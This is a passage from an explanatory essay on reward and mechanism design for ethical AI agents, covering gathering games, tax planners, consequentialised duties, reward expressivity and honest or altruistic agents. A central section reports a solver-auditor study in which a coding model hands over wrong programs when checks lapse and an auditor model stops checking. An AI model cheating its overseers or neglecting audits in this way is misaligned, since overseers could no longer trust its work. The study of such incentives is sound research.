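| Box holds 1 | 2.2 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Box holds 5 | 2.6 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Box holds 15 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

*Apple counts are averages at the end of the simulations.*

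With ethical rewards, agent 2 gathers enough apples to survive and then donates its surplus. Agent 1 takes apples from the box until it has ten, then starts donating too. At a weight of 2.6, donating a spare apple is worth 0.7 × 2.6 − 1 = 0.82 to an agent, whatever the other agent does at that moment.

Both agents survive with every box size, so a designer who cares only about survival has no reason to prefer one size over another. If extra apples also add to welfare, the choice depends on the objective. With the smallest box, the agents hold a total of 43 apples, the same as without ethical rewards, but the worse-off agent has nearly twice as many as it would without them. The largest box produces the most equality, but both agents have fewer apples than with the smallest box because almost 15 apples go unused. The agents keep filling the box after both are safe because the designer rewarded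 donations rather than survival, which the donations were meant to ensure.

### Larger environments

Q-learning becomes impractical when there are too many situations to consider one by one, so two studies from 2025 use deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn the policies. Both put five agents on a much larger map, and the first lets each agent see only the area around it.

In *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) studied a group of two efficient and three inefficient gatherers. They first trained the agents with an ethical weight of 10, to find very ethical behaviour, and then with a weight of zero. For one of the efficient agents, ethical behaviour lowered its individual total from −125.33 to −164.65 and raised its ethical total from −0.28 to 15.33. The two policies are therefore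 equally good for it at a weight of 39.32 ÷ 15.61, or about 2.5. The other efficient agent needs only about 2.1, and the inefficient agents gain from the ethical arrangement anyway. The researchers added a margin and retrained the agents at 2.6. All five agents survived in every simulation at that weight and in none at a weight of zero.

The results also show that choosing a very large weight to be safe would have made every agent worse off. Agents trained at a weight of 10 behaved about as ethically as those trained at 2.6, but all five had lower individual rewards.

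The other study, *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (2025), by largely the same team, finds the weight by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. The researchers first train agents to put ethical rewards strictly ahead of individual ones, which gives them a standard for comparison. They then train new agents with a weight of 5, halfway between 0 and 10. If the new agents earn nearly as much ethical reward as the standard, the researchers look for a lower weight, and otherwise for a higher one. After six rounds, the range is less than 0.2 wide.

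| | Ethical weight | All five survive, without ethical rewards | All five survive, with ethical rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two efficient agents, three inefficient | 2.5 | 10% | 100% |
| Four efficient agents, one inefficient | 1.72 | 66% | 98% |

In the second group, the weakest agent loses out in a way that survival rates don't show. Compared with the standard, its average individual reward falls from −7.9 to −18.1, while the four efficient agents do slightly better. The researchers explain that the efficient agents learned to gather more apples, leaving fewer for the others. Their test for an acceptable weight adds up ethical rewards over the whole group, so it doesn't detect the weakest agent's loss. A designer who wanted maximin would need to check the worst-off agent separately.

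Neither study keeps the formal guarantee. Deep reinforcement learning may not reach an equilibrium, and a training run shows only the behaviour those agents learned. Even if that behaviour is ethical, the same rewards may allow unethical equilibria other agents could reach.

The litter example promotes only civility, and the gathering game promotes only beneficence. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several values for a single agent. In its example, an autonomous vehicle must balance safety, comfort and its own goal, and its behaviour depends on how the designer ranks them.

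### Agents the designer does not train

The method assumes that the designer has the information whose absence makes implementation difficult. To calculate the weight, the designer must know each agent's individual rewards and what it can do. Suppose the designer believes an apple is worth 1 to agent 2 and sets the weight at 2.6, so a donation earns 0.7 × 2.6 = 1.82. If an apple is really worth 2 to agent 2, the agent will keep its surplus.

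The ethical rewards also work only if owners train their agents on them. The researchers intend their environments for outsiders who choose their own learning algorithms, so they combine the individual and ethical rewards into one to stop an agent from pursuing its own goals and ignoring the ethical part. But an owner who wants apples can train an agent on the number of apples instead of the combined reward.

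In one experiment, the agents received individual and ethical rewards separately. When they were set to put their individual rewards first, they ignored the donation box, and only the efficient agent survived. When they were set to put the ethical rewards first, both survived.

A designer who cannot train the agents must offer something they already want. If an agent cares only about apples, the designer would have to give it 1.82 apples for every apple donated to match the value of the ethical reward, and a designer with that many apples could give them directly to agent 1.

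### Taxes in the AI Economist

Taxes are another way to redistribute without changing what agents want. In *The AI Economist* (2020), a simulated social planner learns how to set income tax while the agents learn how to respond. Each agent maximises its own utility, which depends on its after-tax income and how much it works. The planner pursues a social objective, such as a balance between equality and productivity. It can observe public information, including the agents' incomes and resources, but must apply the same brackets and rates to everyone, as in the US federal income tax.

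Training the planner and the agents at the same time is unstable, because the best tax depends on how the agents behave and their best behaviour depends on the tax. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the system in two phases. The agents first adapted to random taxes, and then the planner began to learn alongside them.

For a simple one-period economy, the economist Emmanuel Saez developed a formula for the best tax. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the planner's tax schedule matched that formula to within statistical noise. In more complex economies, a 2021 version of *The AI Economist* reports that the planner's taxes produced higher utilitarian welfare and a better trade-off between equality and productivity than the comparison taxes, even though the agents learned to game the tax system.

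The best box size still depends on the planner's objective. One simple way to combine equality and productivity is to multiply total output by one minus the Gini ratio. In the gathering game, counting only the apples that agents hold, this product is about 17 without ethical rewards, 31 with the smallest box, 30 with the middle one and 25 with the largest. A planner with this objective would choose the smallest box, while one that cared only about equality would choose the largest. The 2026 survey likewise finds that the ranking of the AI Economist's taxes depends on the welfare function.

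A tax works on agents the designer did not train, provided the designer has predicted their responses. The AI Economist learned its taxes from simulated agents with a limited set of actions. Real taxpayers could respond in ways the simulation leaves out, such as by moving abroad, and the survey warns that such responses could also change how the taxes rank. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a companion paper, calls its simulation a proof of concept and does not endorse using the learned policies in actual policymaking.

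## A duty written as a penalty: the solver and the auditor

The designer of the gathering game could see every donation and reward it, but some breaches of duty are hidden until somebody checks. For example, an agent that writes code should not hand over work it knows to be wrong, yet faulty code can look as good as sound code. A designer who wants to penalise this breach must therefore also give someone a reason to test the code.

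Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, using a model from the economics of crime. In 1968 Gary Becker described an offender as someone who weighs the gain from a crime against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment. In the AI version, a *solver* gives an answer and an *auditor* decides whether to have it checked. The solver gains something extra from a persuasive wrong answer, because training on human ratings can reward answers that merely sound right. The researchers use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, and do not assume that a language model consciously weighs rewards.

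### When a penalty deters

Suppose that checks are always accurate. The solver receives r for an answer that passes a check or that nobody checks. If a check finds the answer wrong, the solver loses a penalty F. A wrong answer also brings an extra gain G. If the auditor checks with probability p, the solver expects

- r from complying, and
- r + G − pF from a wrong answer.

The solver does at least as well by complying when pF ≥ G, where p is the probability of detection, F is the penalty and G is the gain from not complying. With a gain of 0.5 and a penalty of 2, the auditor must check at least 25 per cent of answers. With a penalty of 4, checking 12.5 per cent is enough. A designer might therefore hope that raising the penalty would increase compliance, or maintain it with fewer checks.

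But the auditor has its own incentives. Suppose it earns 1 for catching a wrong answer, loses 0.2 for challenging a correct one, and pays 0.1 for every check. If a share c of answers comply, a check is worth

(1 − c) × 1 − c × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.9 − 1.2c,

which is positive only if c is below 75 per cent. If the solver always complied, the auditor would stop checking. The solver would then start to cheat, the auditor would start checking again, and the solver would go back to complying. The only equilibrium is one in which both randomise, each at the rate that makes the other indifferent:

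| | Answers checked | Answers that comply |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 2, reward of 1 for a catch | 25% | 75% |
| Penalty of 4, reward of 1 for a catch | 12.5% | 75% |
| Penalty of 2, reward of 2 for a catch | 25% | 86% |

Doubling the penalty eventually halves how often the auditor checks, but doesn't change how often the solver complies. At first the solver complies more, but then checks catch too little to be worthwhile, and the auditor cuts back until cheating is worthwhile again. Compliance stays higher only if the auditor's rewards improve. Economists knew about this "paradox of penalties" long before anyone applied it to AI. Agarwal and colleagues report that in laboratory experiments, heavier punishment reduces inspection, but people also respond to the punishment more than they would in equilibrium.

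The designer most wants a solver that always complies and an auditor that never has to check. In this game, no fixed set of rewards makes that an equilibrium if cheating brings any gain. The designer can do better by committing to some checks itself. In a protocol that the researchers propose but did not test, a judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. If that share is slightly above 25 per cent, a penalty of 2 deters the solver even if the auditor does nothing. Heavier penalties now reduce the number of checks needed, as Becker's model suggests. With a penalty of 50, the share needs to be only slightly above 1 per cent.

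This assumes an accurate judge. If the judge condemns 90 per cent of the wrong answers it reviews and 10 per cent of the correct ones, a reviewed wrong answer is only 80 percentage points more likely to be condemned than a correct one, and the share of answers reviewed must rise from 25 to about 31 per cent. A heavy penalty also falls on some honest solvers whose correct answers are condemned.

### The coding experiment

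Agarwal and colleagues' main proposal is to keep changing the rewards as the agents learn. They tested it with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight language model, one acting as the solver and the other as the auditor. For each programming task, the solver wrote a program or abstained. The auditor read the program and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or abstained. The researchers then ran the program on the benchmark's own tests to see whether it was correct.

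They scored each outcome by its value to a human overseer:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct program, no false alarm | 1 |
| Wrong program, caught | 0.5 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Correct program, false alarm | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, not caught | −1 |

A controller chose one of eight reward schedules, and the researchers trained first the solver and then the auditor on it for 75 steps each. The controller used the overseer's average score to choose the next schedule, favouring schedules that had recently scored well while still trying the others. It did this 80 times. The models did not receive the overseer's scores as rewards.

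By the end of training, 28.6 per cent of the solver's responses to 200 held-out tasks were wrong programs, down from 61.9 per cent at the start. Three comparison runs with the same number of training steps ended between 59.8 and 62.2 per cent. Two trained both models on a fixed schedule, and the third trained the solver alone.

In one of the fixed runs, the auditor stopped checking, much as the theory predicts. It could lose points for a false alarm or an unusable test, but not for staying silent about a wrong program. As the solver improved, the auditor caught fewer wrong programs, and by the middle of training it was abstaining on 99.7 per cent of programs. The solver received 0.1 for an undetected wrong program, the same as for abstaining, so it lost nothing by submitting a program it doubted.

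The solver trained with changing rewards abstained much more often, mostly on tasks it would have failed. When it had to write a program for every task, 86 per cent of its programs failed on the tasks it would have declined, compared with 58 per cent on all tasks. A solver trained alone with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining did not learn to be this selective, and abstained 97.5 per cent of the time.

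On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, the changing rewards reduced wrong programs to 57 per cent, compared with 84 per cent under one of the fixed schedules. But the solver also produced fewer correct programs, and it abstained so often that the overseer's score was lower than with the original, untrained models.

The researchers ran each method only once. They also tested only one of the controller's eight schedules without switching, so one of the other seven might have done as well as the controller if used throughout.

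### A price or a duty

The overseer's scores do not quite express the duty. A wrong program scores 0.5 if the auditor catches it and −1 if not, while an abstention scores 0.1. If the auditor catches more than about 73 per cent of errors, a wrong program therefore scores higher on average than an abstention. An overseer with these values would then want the solver to hand over work it knew to be wrong, which the duty forbids however good the auditor is.

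The penalties also depend on whether the program is wrong, not on whether the solver knew it, so an honest mistake gets the same penalty as a deliberate one. As in Solomon's case, the morally relevant fact is hidden from the designer, who has to rely on its effect on the agent's choices. A solver that expects its program to fail expects to be penalized more often, so the penalty discourages knowing violations most. But it also discourages honest attempts at hard problems.

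Any finite penalty also fails to deter cheating when the gain is large enough. With a penalty of 2 and checks on 25 per cent of answers, the expected penalty is 0.5, so the solver complies when the gain from cheating is 0.4 and cheats when it is 0.6. Even if cheating were always detected, the penalty would deter only gains of up to 2. In the gathering game, the designer could make the ethical weight large enough by calculating the largest temptation in the game. An agent that later meets a larger temptation has a reason to give in.

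An infinite penalty removes this limit, but any chance of incurring it, even one in a million, is an infinite expected loss. The solver would therefore abstain unless it was certain that its program was correct. If abstaining also carried a tiny risk of a violation, every option would have the same infinite expected loss, and the solver would have no reason to prefer the safest.

A *lexically prior* duty handles that last case better. The agent first compares options by their probability of a violation and considers other benefits only to break ties, so it chooses the safest option. But the smallest difference in risk still outweighs any benefit, so the agent would withhold an urgent repair to a hospital's software to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of error.

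A designer could define the violation more narrowly, as handing over work that the solver believes is probably wrong, so that a small doubt would not count. But accepting a difficult job slightly raises the chance that the solver will later hand over such work, so a solver that put this duty lexically first would refuse the job.

### Whose violations count

Suppose solvers 2 and 3 are each about to hand over work they know is wrong. Solver 1 can stop them by submitting a test report it knows is false, which would lead the client to cancel both jobs.

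| | Solver 1 submits the false report | Solver 1 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Violations by solver 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Violations by solvers 2 and 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Solver 1's payoff if everyone's violations count | −1 | −2 |
| Solver 1's payoff if only its own count | −1 | 0 |

If the payoff counts everyone's violations, solver 1 does best by committing one violation to prevent two. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, recalls Robert Nozick's objection to such a "utilitarianism of rights". For Nozick, rights constrain what each person may do, so no one may violate a right even to reduce the total number of violations.

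If the payoff counts only solver 1's own violations, solver 1 refuses to submit the false report. But the solvers then no longer share an objective. Under the same rule, solver 2 loses 1 if its job goes ahead and nothing if solver 1 prevents it, so solver 2 would like solver 1 to submit the false report. Implementation does not require agents to want the same thing, but the conflict is a problem for a designer who wants as few violations as possible overall, because agents who keep to their own duties may leave the total higher than it could be. The conflict disappears if the penalties deter every agent, since there are then no violations to prevent.

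A penalty for an agent's own violations still lets it trade present violations against future ones. A reinforcement learner usually maximises the sum of its present and future rewards, so it would commit one violation today to avoid committing two tomorrow. A Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discussion of the anthology *Consequentialism* makes the same point about killing. If you may not kill now to prevent yourself from killing later, the ranking of outcomes must depend on when you choose as well as on who you are.

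### Recasting duties as goals

Philosophers call this strategy *consequentialising*. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore (2007) takes the factors that bear on whether an act is right under a moral theory and uses them to rank outcomes instead. If breaking a promise is wrong, an outcome in which the agent breaks a promise ranks lower. The agent then always chooses the highest-ranked outcome. Portmore argues that this works for any plausible moral theory.

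James Dreier goes further, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, and regards a theory of duties and its recast version as two notations for the same view, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. For an absolute duty, he proposed giving violations a "lexically prior negative weight", which brings back the problem of tiny risks.

Brown replies that some theories cannot be recast as consequentialist. He defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds and that an act is right if and only if it leads to a world ranked highest among those available. He proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions, and familiar theories violate each of them.

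The first is that the right choice between two outcomes does not depend on who is choosing. Duties about one's own acts break this condition. Solver 1 should choose the outcome in which solver 1 commits no violation, but if solver 2 had to choose between the same two outcomes, it should choose the one in which solver 2 commits none.

Another condition is that the agent always has at least one right act available. Suppose a solver has promised to deliver a program tonight but has only a faulty one. If keeping promises and not handing over faulty work are both absolute duties, every option is wrong. A payoff function cannot represent this, because at least one of finitely many options always has the highest payoff.

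The remaining condition is consistency. If x is right and y is wrong in one situation, y must be wrong whenever x is available. Rules that require only a good enough result can violate this. Suppose a solver may deliver any program at least 80 per cent as useful as the best one available. If the options are worth 100, 80 and 60, it may deliver the first or the second. If the third option is worth 120 instead, the minimum rises to 96, so the first is still acceptable but the second is not.

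Defenders of consequentialising have answers. Dreier considers theories implausible anyway if they allow situations in which every option is wrong. Martin Peterson would allow a circular ranking, in which every option is worse than some other, though numerical payoffs cannot represent such a ranking. For duties about one's own acts, Portmore and others let each agent have its own ranking. Portmore's encyclopedia entry justifies this on the grounds that people have a special responsibility for their own actions.

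Brown objects that such a view no longer has one good that everyone should maximise. A single ranking would have to compare solver 1's violation, from solver 1's point of view, with solver 2's violation, from solver 2's point of view. But neither solver ever has to choose between the two, so nothing about what each should do settles the comparison. For the same reason, the designer of a mechanism could not make interpersonal comparisons of welfare.

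Separate rankings may be enough for a designer who only wants agents to behave well, since each agent can have its own payoffs. Philosophers require a recast theory to agree with the original in every possible situation, so a penalty that matches a duty only for gains of up to 2 does not meet their higher standard.

Critics also object that the recast theory gives the wrong reason for acting. Christopher Howard considers a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. He argues that you should refuse because of the value of your potential victim, not because you prefer to keep your own hands clean. Portmore replies that this preference can derive from the victim's value. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* treats whether we should recast theories as a more important question than whether we can. Seth Lazar has a practical motive for recasting duties, which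 is to apply decision theory to them when outcomes are uncertain, and a designer of rewards has much the same motive.

### What a reward function can express

Computer scientists have asked a similar question about reinforcement learning. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues tested this for *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action, not on what happened before. They proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks have no such reward function, even when the task is only to make certain policies better than all others.

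A duty to treat like cases alike has the same structure as one of their examples. Suppose an agent marks two exam papers and may mark strictly or leniently, as long as it treats both the same way. It earns s₁ for marking the first paper strictly and l₁ for marking it leniently, and s₂ or l₂ for the second. The consistent policies then earn s₁ + s₂ and l₁ + l₂, while the inconsistent ones earn s₁ + l₂ and l₁ + s₂. Both pairs have the same total, so the two consistent policies cannot both earn more than both inconsistent ones. The designer can solve this by including how the agent marked the first paper in the description of the second situation, but in longer tasks the number of possible histories quickly becomes unmanageable.

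Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient method that finds a suitable reward function whenever one exists in a known, finite environment. But the same task may need different reward functions in different environments, so a designer who does not know where the agent will act may be unable to write the duty into its rewards.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) specifies the requirements a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without accepting or rejecting the hypothesis itself. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) summarises these requirements as the four standard axioms of expected utility plus one about time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a single reward therefore cannot encode goals that treat some values as incomparable or incommensurable.

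One of the standard axioms, continuity, rules out lexically prior duties. If a correct program is better than abstaining and abstaining is better than a violation, continuity requires some lottery between the correct program and the violation to be as good as abstaining. For an agent with a lexically prior duty, any chance of a violation makes the lottery worse than abstaining.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider an agent with several rewards, such as one for usefulness and one for compliance. They prove that a single Markov reward can rank all policies in the same way as a rule for combining these rewards only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Outside trivial cases, this excludes lexical priority, maximin and the rule of maximising usefulness once compliance reaches a set level. If the rewards belong to different agents, a designer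 can use a single team reward to rank policies by a weighted sum of the agents' rewards, but not by how the worst-off agent fares.

This is compatible with the theorem behind the ethical weight, which requires only that the ethical policy be optimal. Skalse and Abate agree that it is easy to make a single chosen policy optimal. But training often stops short of the optimum, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too. Suppose policy A has a usefulness of 4.8 and never violates the duty, while policy B has a usefulness of 5 and a 1 per cent chance of a violation. With a penalty of 10, B scores 4.9 and beats A. A penalty of 100 reduces B's score to 4, but an equally useful policy with a 0.1 per cent chance of a violation would still score 4.9. Under any finite penalty, a policy as useful as B will beat A if its chance of a violation is small enough.

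Rewards can express more objectives when they are kept separate. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that a reward with several components can single out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives an axiomatic framework for lexical priority.

Some duties concern what remains possible rather than what happens. Skalse and Abate give the example of instructing an agent to always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does. They prove that a single Markov reward usually cannot express such instructions. Rights understood as powers are similar, and so is a solver's duty to keep its work open to inspection. Whether the solver fulfils that duty depends on what the auditor could have checked, even if the auditor never looks.

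## Agents trained to be altruistic or honest

If a duty is hard to write into rewards, a designer might instead train agents to care about one another, or about telling the truth, and then set the rules they play under. However, some kinds of morality make the designer's job harder.

Savva and colleagues study a demanding kind of altruism using the *Berge equilibrium*, a concept Claude Berge introduced in 1957. In this equilibrium, each agent's opponents together do the best they can for that agent, given its own strategy. If messages m form a Berge equilibrium with outcome g(m), every agent i must like g(m) at least as much as g(mᵢ, m′₋ᵢ), whatever messages m′₋ᵢ the others could send instead. A Nash equilibrium instead compares g(m) with the outcomes agent i could reach by changing its own message while the others' messages stay fixed.

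This altruism solves the prisoner's dilemma. When Prude and Lewd each had a copy of the book, self-interest led Lewd alone to read, although both would have preferred Prude alone to read. An altruistic Lewd doesn't read, because that is best for Prude whatever Prude does. An altruistic Prude reads, because that is always best for Lewd. The only Berge equilibrium is therefore for Prude alone to read, as both prefer.

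With three agents, doing what is best for one can rule out doing what is best for another. In the king-maker game, agent 1 names agent 2 or agent 3 as king, and the king chooses a, b or c. Suppose agent 1 likes a best and agent 3 likes b best. Whichever king agent 1 names can choose a, so any Berge equilibrium must result in a. But whatever agent 3 would choose as king, agent 1 can name agent 2, who can choose b, so any Berge equilibrium must also result in b. The game therefore has no Berge equilibrium under these preferences.

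### Goals that altruists cannot implement

Another mechanism might do better, but for some modest goals none does. Savva and colleagues give an example in which the designer wants to accept every weakly efficient outcome:

| | Agent 1, best to worst | Agent 2, best to worst | Agent 3, best to worst | Weakly efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | x, y, z | z, x, y | y, x, z | x, y, z |
| State 2 | y, z, x | z, y, x | y, z, x | y, z |

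Suppose some mechanism fully implements this rule in Berge equilibrium. It must then have an equilibrium that leads to z in state 1, another that leads to x in state 1, and another that leads to z in state 2. Let agent 1 send its message from the first of these, agent 2 its message from the second, and agent 3 its message from the third. The mechanism has to produce some outcome:

- If it produces x, the others could have given agent 1 something it prefers to z in state 1.
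- If it produces z, the others could have given agent 2 something it prefers to x in state 1.
- If it produces y, the others could have given agent 3 something it prefers to z in state 2.

Each case contradicts the assumption that the original messages were an equilibrium, so no such mechanism exists. A mechanism can implement the same rule among three or more self-interested agents.

The king-maker rule fails for a similar reason. In the original committee, it accepts a and b, but agent 1 ranks b last and agent 3 ranks a last. In an equilibrium that leads to b, agent 1's message must force b whatever the others do, because they could otherwise bring about something agent 1 likes better. Likewise, in an equilibrium that leads to a, agent 3's message must force a. If agents 1 and 3 sent these messages together, the outcome would have to be both b and a.

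### Why mutual protection backfires

Savva and colleagues describe each agent as protected by its opponents, but this protection forces the designer to limit how good an outcome the others can secure for that agent. Sometimes a rule must give an agent an outcome it likes less than others. The other agents are then doing their best for that agent only if they cannot reach any outcome it prefers. The agent's own message must therefore block those better outcomes, and it still blocks them when the other agents send messages meant for different states. With several agents, these limits can together rule out every outcome.

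When agents are self-interested, a mechanism has to guard only against deviations by one agent at a time. If agents 1 and 2 announce one state and agent 3 announces another, the designer can treat agent 3 as the deviator. A Berge equilibrium must also withstand joint deviations by all agents but one. Agent 3 may then be the only agent that has not deviated, so the designer cannot tell whose request to refuse.

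The main theorem is that if the agents may have any strict rankings, every weakly efficient rule that can be implemented in Berge equilibrium is dictatorial, however many agents there are. Under Nash equilibrium, the corresponding result holds only for two agents.

The proof supposes that nobody is a dictator. For each agent, there is then a state in which the rule accepts an outcome other than that agent's favourite. This outcome is the agent's target, and each agent sends its message from the equilibrium that leads to its own target. Because of the ceilings, the result, w, is no better for any agent than its target. In a new state, each agent ranks everything it preferred to its target first, then w, then the rest. The same messages are a Berge equilibrium in this state, so the rule must accept w. No single outcome can therefore be better than every agent's target, because everyone would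 prefer it to w and the rule would be inefficient.

The last step constructs a case in which one outcome improves on all three agents' targets. Suppose outcome a improves on agent 1's target, b on agent 2's and c on agent 3's. Take a state in which all three agents prefer these outcomes to everything else, and agent 1 ranks them c, b, a, agent 2 ranks them a, c, b, and agent 3 ranks them b, a, c. An efficient rule must accept one of them, say a. Agents 1 and 3 prefer b to a, so let a in this state be their new target. Agent 2 keeps its old target, which b improves on. Now b improves on all three targets, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning applies if the rule accepts b or c.

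A second theorem shows that self-interested agents can implement every goal that strategic altruists can. With three or more agents, they can also implement some goals that strategic altruists can't, such as the weak Pareto and king-maker rules. Savva and colleagues call this loss an "altruism tax". With two agents there is no loss, because each in effect chooses for the other, and swapping their messages turns a Berge equilibrium into a Nash equilibrium.

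The tax can also be lower when the designer knows something about the agents' preferences. Suppose the designer must pair people off and everyone considers staying single the worst outcome. A matching is stable if no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Strategic altruists can implement the set of stable matchings, because an outcome in which people stay single exceeds nobody's ceiling.

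### Altruism in strategies and in preferences

These results concern agents that are altruistic in how they play. A strategic altruist still has its own ranking of the outcomes, which the other agents try to satisfy. Training could instead change an agent's ranking so that it prefers outcomes that are good for others and pursues them as single-mindedly as a selfish agent pursues its own gain. Agents trained this way play Nash equilibria, and Maskin's theorems apply to their new preferences. They can also trade off one agent's interests against another's, which Berge equilibrium does not allow.

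Altruistic preferences can make it possible to implement an objective that otherwise couldn't be implemented. In the earlier division between A and B, no mechanism could give a utilitarian designer x in state 1 and y in state 2. But if A also wants to maximize the sum of their utilities, it prefers x in state 1 and y in state 2. A's choices now reflect the comparison between its utility and B's, so the designer can let A decide. A need not be fully impartial, since its ranking still reverses between the states if it gives B's utility 0.8 times the weight of its own.

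However, A must know how strongly B feels, on the scale the designer has in mind. Training must also have given A the intended preference, since A is now a dictator and the mechanism provides no check on A.

### One slightly honest agent

Honesty helps the designer more reliably than strategic altruism, and a small amount of honesty is enough. *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals* (Dutta and Sen, 2011) calls an agent *partially honest* if it prefers a true report to a false one whenever the truth brings an outcome at least as good for it, so such an agent still lies when a lie would bring it a better outcome.

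Dutta and Sen prove that with three or more agents, at least one of them partially honest, any rule that satisfies no veto power can be implemented in Nash equilibrium, even if it is not monotonic. Their mechanism resembles Maskin's general mechanism, except that the designer always ignores a lone dissenter. If more than one agent dissents, the agent who announces the highest number gets the outcome it asks for.

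In the five-agent Borda example, b wins in state 1 and a wins in state 2. Suppose the true state is 2, but all five agents announce state 1 and outcome b. No agent can change the outcome alone, so five purely self-interested agents could keep announcing state 1. A partially honest agent would rather announce the true state, because the outcome is b either way. Once it does, one of the agents who prefer a can also change its announcement, name the highest number and get a. So the false agreement is not an equilibrium.

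The designer must know that at least one agent is partially honest, but need not know which one. The result holds even if one particular agent is partially honest only with a small probability. If all agents are partially honest, and the setting meets a further condition that standard models of exchange satisfy, telling the truth can be a strictly dominant strategy for any rule with one outcome per state, and the designer then does not need a contest over numbers. Two-agent problems remain harder, but partial honesty makes it possible to implement some efficient rules that the dictatorship theorem for two agents would otherwise exclude.

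The mechanism works by making a lone report harmless to the agent who sends it. If the honest agent suspects that another agent will also break away, it might expect its report to affect the outcome and prefer to lie. A slightly stronger dislike of lying would outweigh a small enough risk. Dutta and Sen describe a result by Hitoshi Matsushima in which all agents suffer a small loss from lying. With three or more such agents, a designer who can also impose small fines can implement any rule with one outcome per state. The result assumes that agents rule out strictly dominated strategies, then any that become strictly dominated as a result, and so on.

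What the agent wants to be honest about also matters. Lombardi and Yoshihara (2017), in *Treading a fine line*, test the theorem with agents whose standard of honesty covers only part of the group, including themselves. In the Borda example, three of the agents have the same ranking in both states. If the only honest agent is one of these three and cares only about reporting its own ranking correctly, announcing state 1 does not violate its standard, so it has no reason to break the false agreement. Training an agent never to misstate its own preferences would therefore not be enough.

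### Reporting facts that leave no trace in preferences

Dutta and Sen define a state as a list of the agents' preferences. But their proof holds even if those preferences are the same in the true state and the announced one, so the same mechanism works when the state also includes any other fact that all the agents know.

In Solomon's hardest case, the child is worth 100 to both women whoever the mother is, so no mechanism can solve it if the agents are purely self-interested. Suppose there is also a midwife who knows the truth, and Solomon can give a sum of money to any of the three. Each wants the money, so no two of them have the same favourite outcome, and the no-veto-power condition holds automatically. If all three say that Ann is the mother when Beth is, any of them who is partially honest would rather name Beth. This breaks the false agreement, as in the Borda example, even though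 nobody's preferences over outcomes depend on who the mother is.

*Epistemological Implementation of Social Choice Functions* weakens the assumption further. With three or more fully informed agents, any rule with one outcome per state is uniquely implementable, provided that it is never common knowledge that all the agents are selfish. They may in fact all be selfish, as long as some doubt about this remains at some level of their beliefs about one another's beliefs.

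A designer who cannot count on any honesty can use hard evidence instead. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021) points out that if agents' preferences are the same in every state, any rule that chooses different outcomes in different states violates Maskin monotonicity. In the paper's mechanism, agents support their claims with evidence and face monetary penalties for false ones. In equilibrium, they tell the truth, present the cheapest sufficient evidence and pay no penalties.

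Interpersonal comparisons are harder to report than who a child's mother is. B may know how much it wants y, but judging whether its gain exceeds A's loss requires measuring both on one scale. If the agents can do this and agree on the answer, one partially honest agent allows the designer to implement the utilitarian sum or maximin in settings where the no-veto-power condition holds. If they cannot, honest agents will report only their opinions, because honesty removes the incentive to lie about a comparison but does not provide the knowledge needed to make one.

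### Kantian agents

Another kind of moral agent pursues its own interest but asks what would happen if everyone acted as it did. In *Kantian Equilibrium*, Roemer (2010) considers games in which each player chooses a contribution. The players are in a *Kantian equilibrium* if none of them would prefer all contributions to be multiplied by the same factor.

Suppose two agents contribute c₁ and c₂ to a public good, and agent i's payoff is c₁ + c₂ − cᵢ²/2. In Nash equilibrium, each contributes 1 and gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Two Kantian agents would both prefer to double these contributions, which would give each of them 4 − 2 = 2. Multiplying the new contributions by r would give each 4r − 2r², which is highest when r is 1, so neither wants a further change. Roemer proves that Kantian equilibria are Pareto efficient, but this result has to exclude zero contributions, which are also a Kantian equilibrium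 because multiplying them by any factor leaves them at zero.

Kantian reasoning secures efficiency, but the distribution of payoffs depends on how the designer measures contributions. Suppose agent 2 must contribute at least 1, and the common factor applies only to what it gives beyond that. In equilibrium, agent 1 then contributes about 1.75 and agent 2 about 2.32. The outcome is still efficient, but agent 1 now gets 2.54 and agent 2 gets 1.38, which is less than agent 2 would get if both were self-interested.

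Kantian agents can implement efficient rules that are not dictatorial, but perhaps not many. Roemer (2018) studies groups that produce something together and finds that, when the members reason in this way, the efficient ways of sharing the output are equal division, division in proportion to effort, and mixtures of the two. If two workers put in three hours and one hour and produce 40 units, proportional division gives them 30 and 10, equal division gives them 20 each, and mixtures fall in between. Savva and colleagues say it is an open problem what Kantian agents can implement when they may have any rankings.

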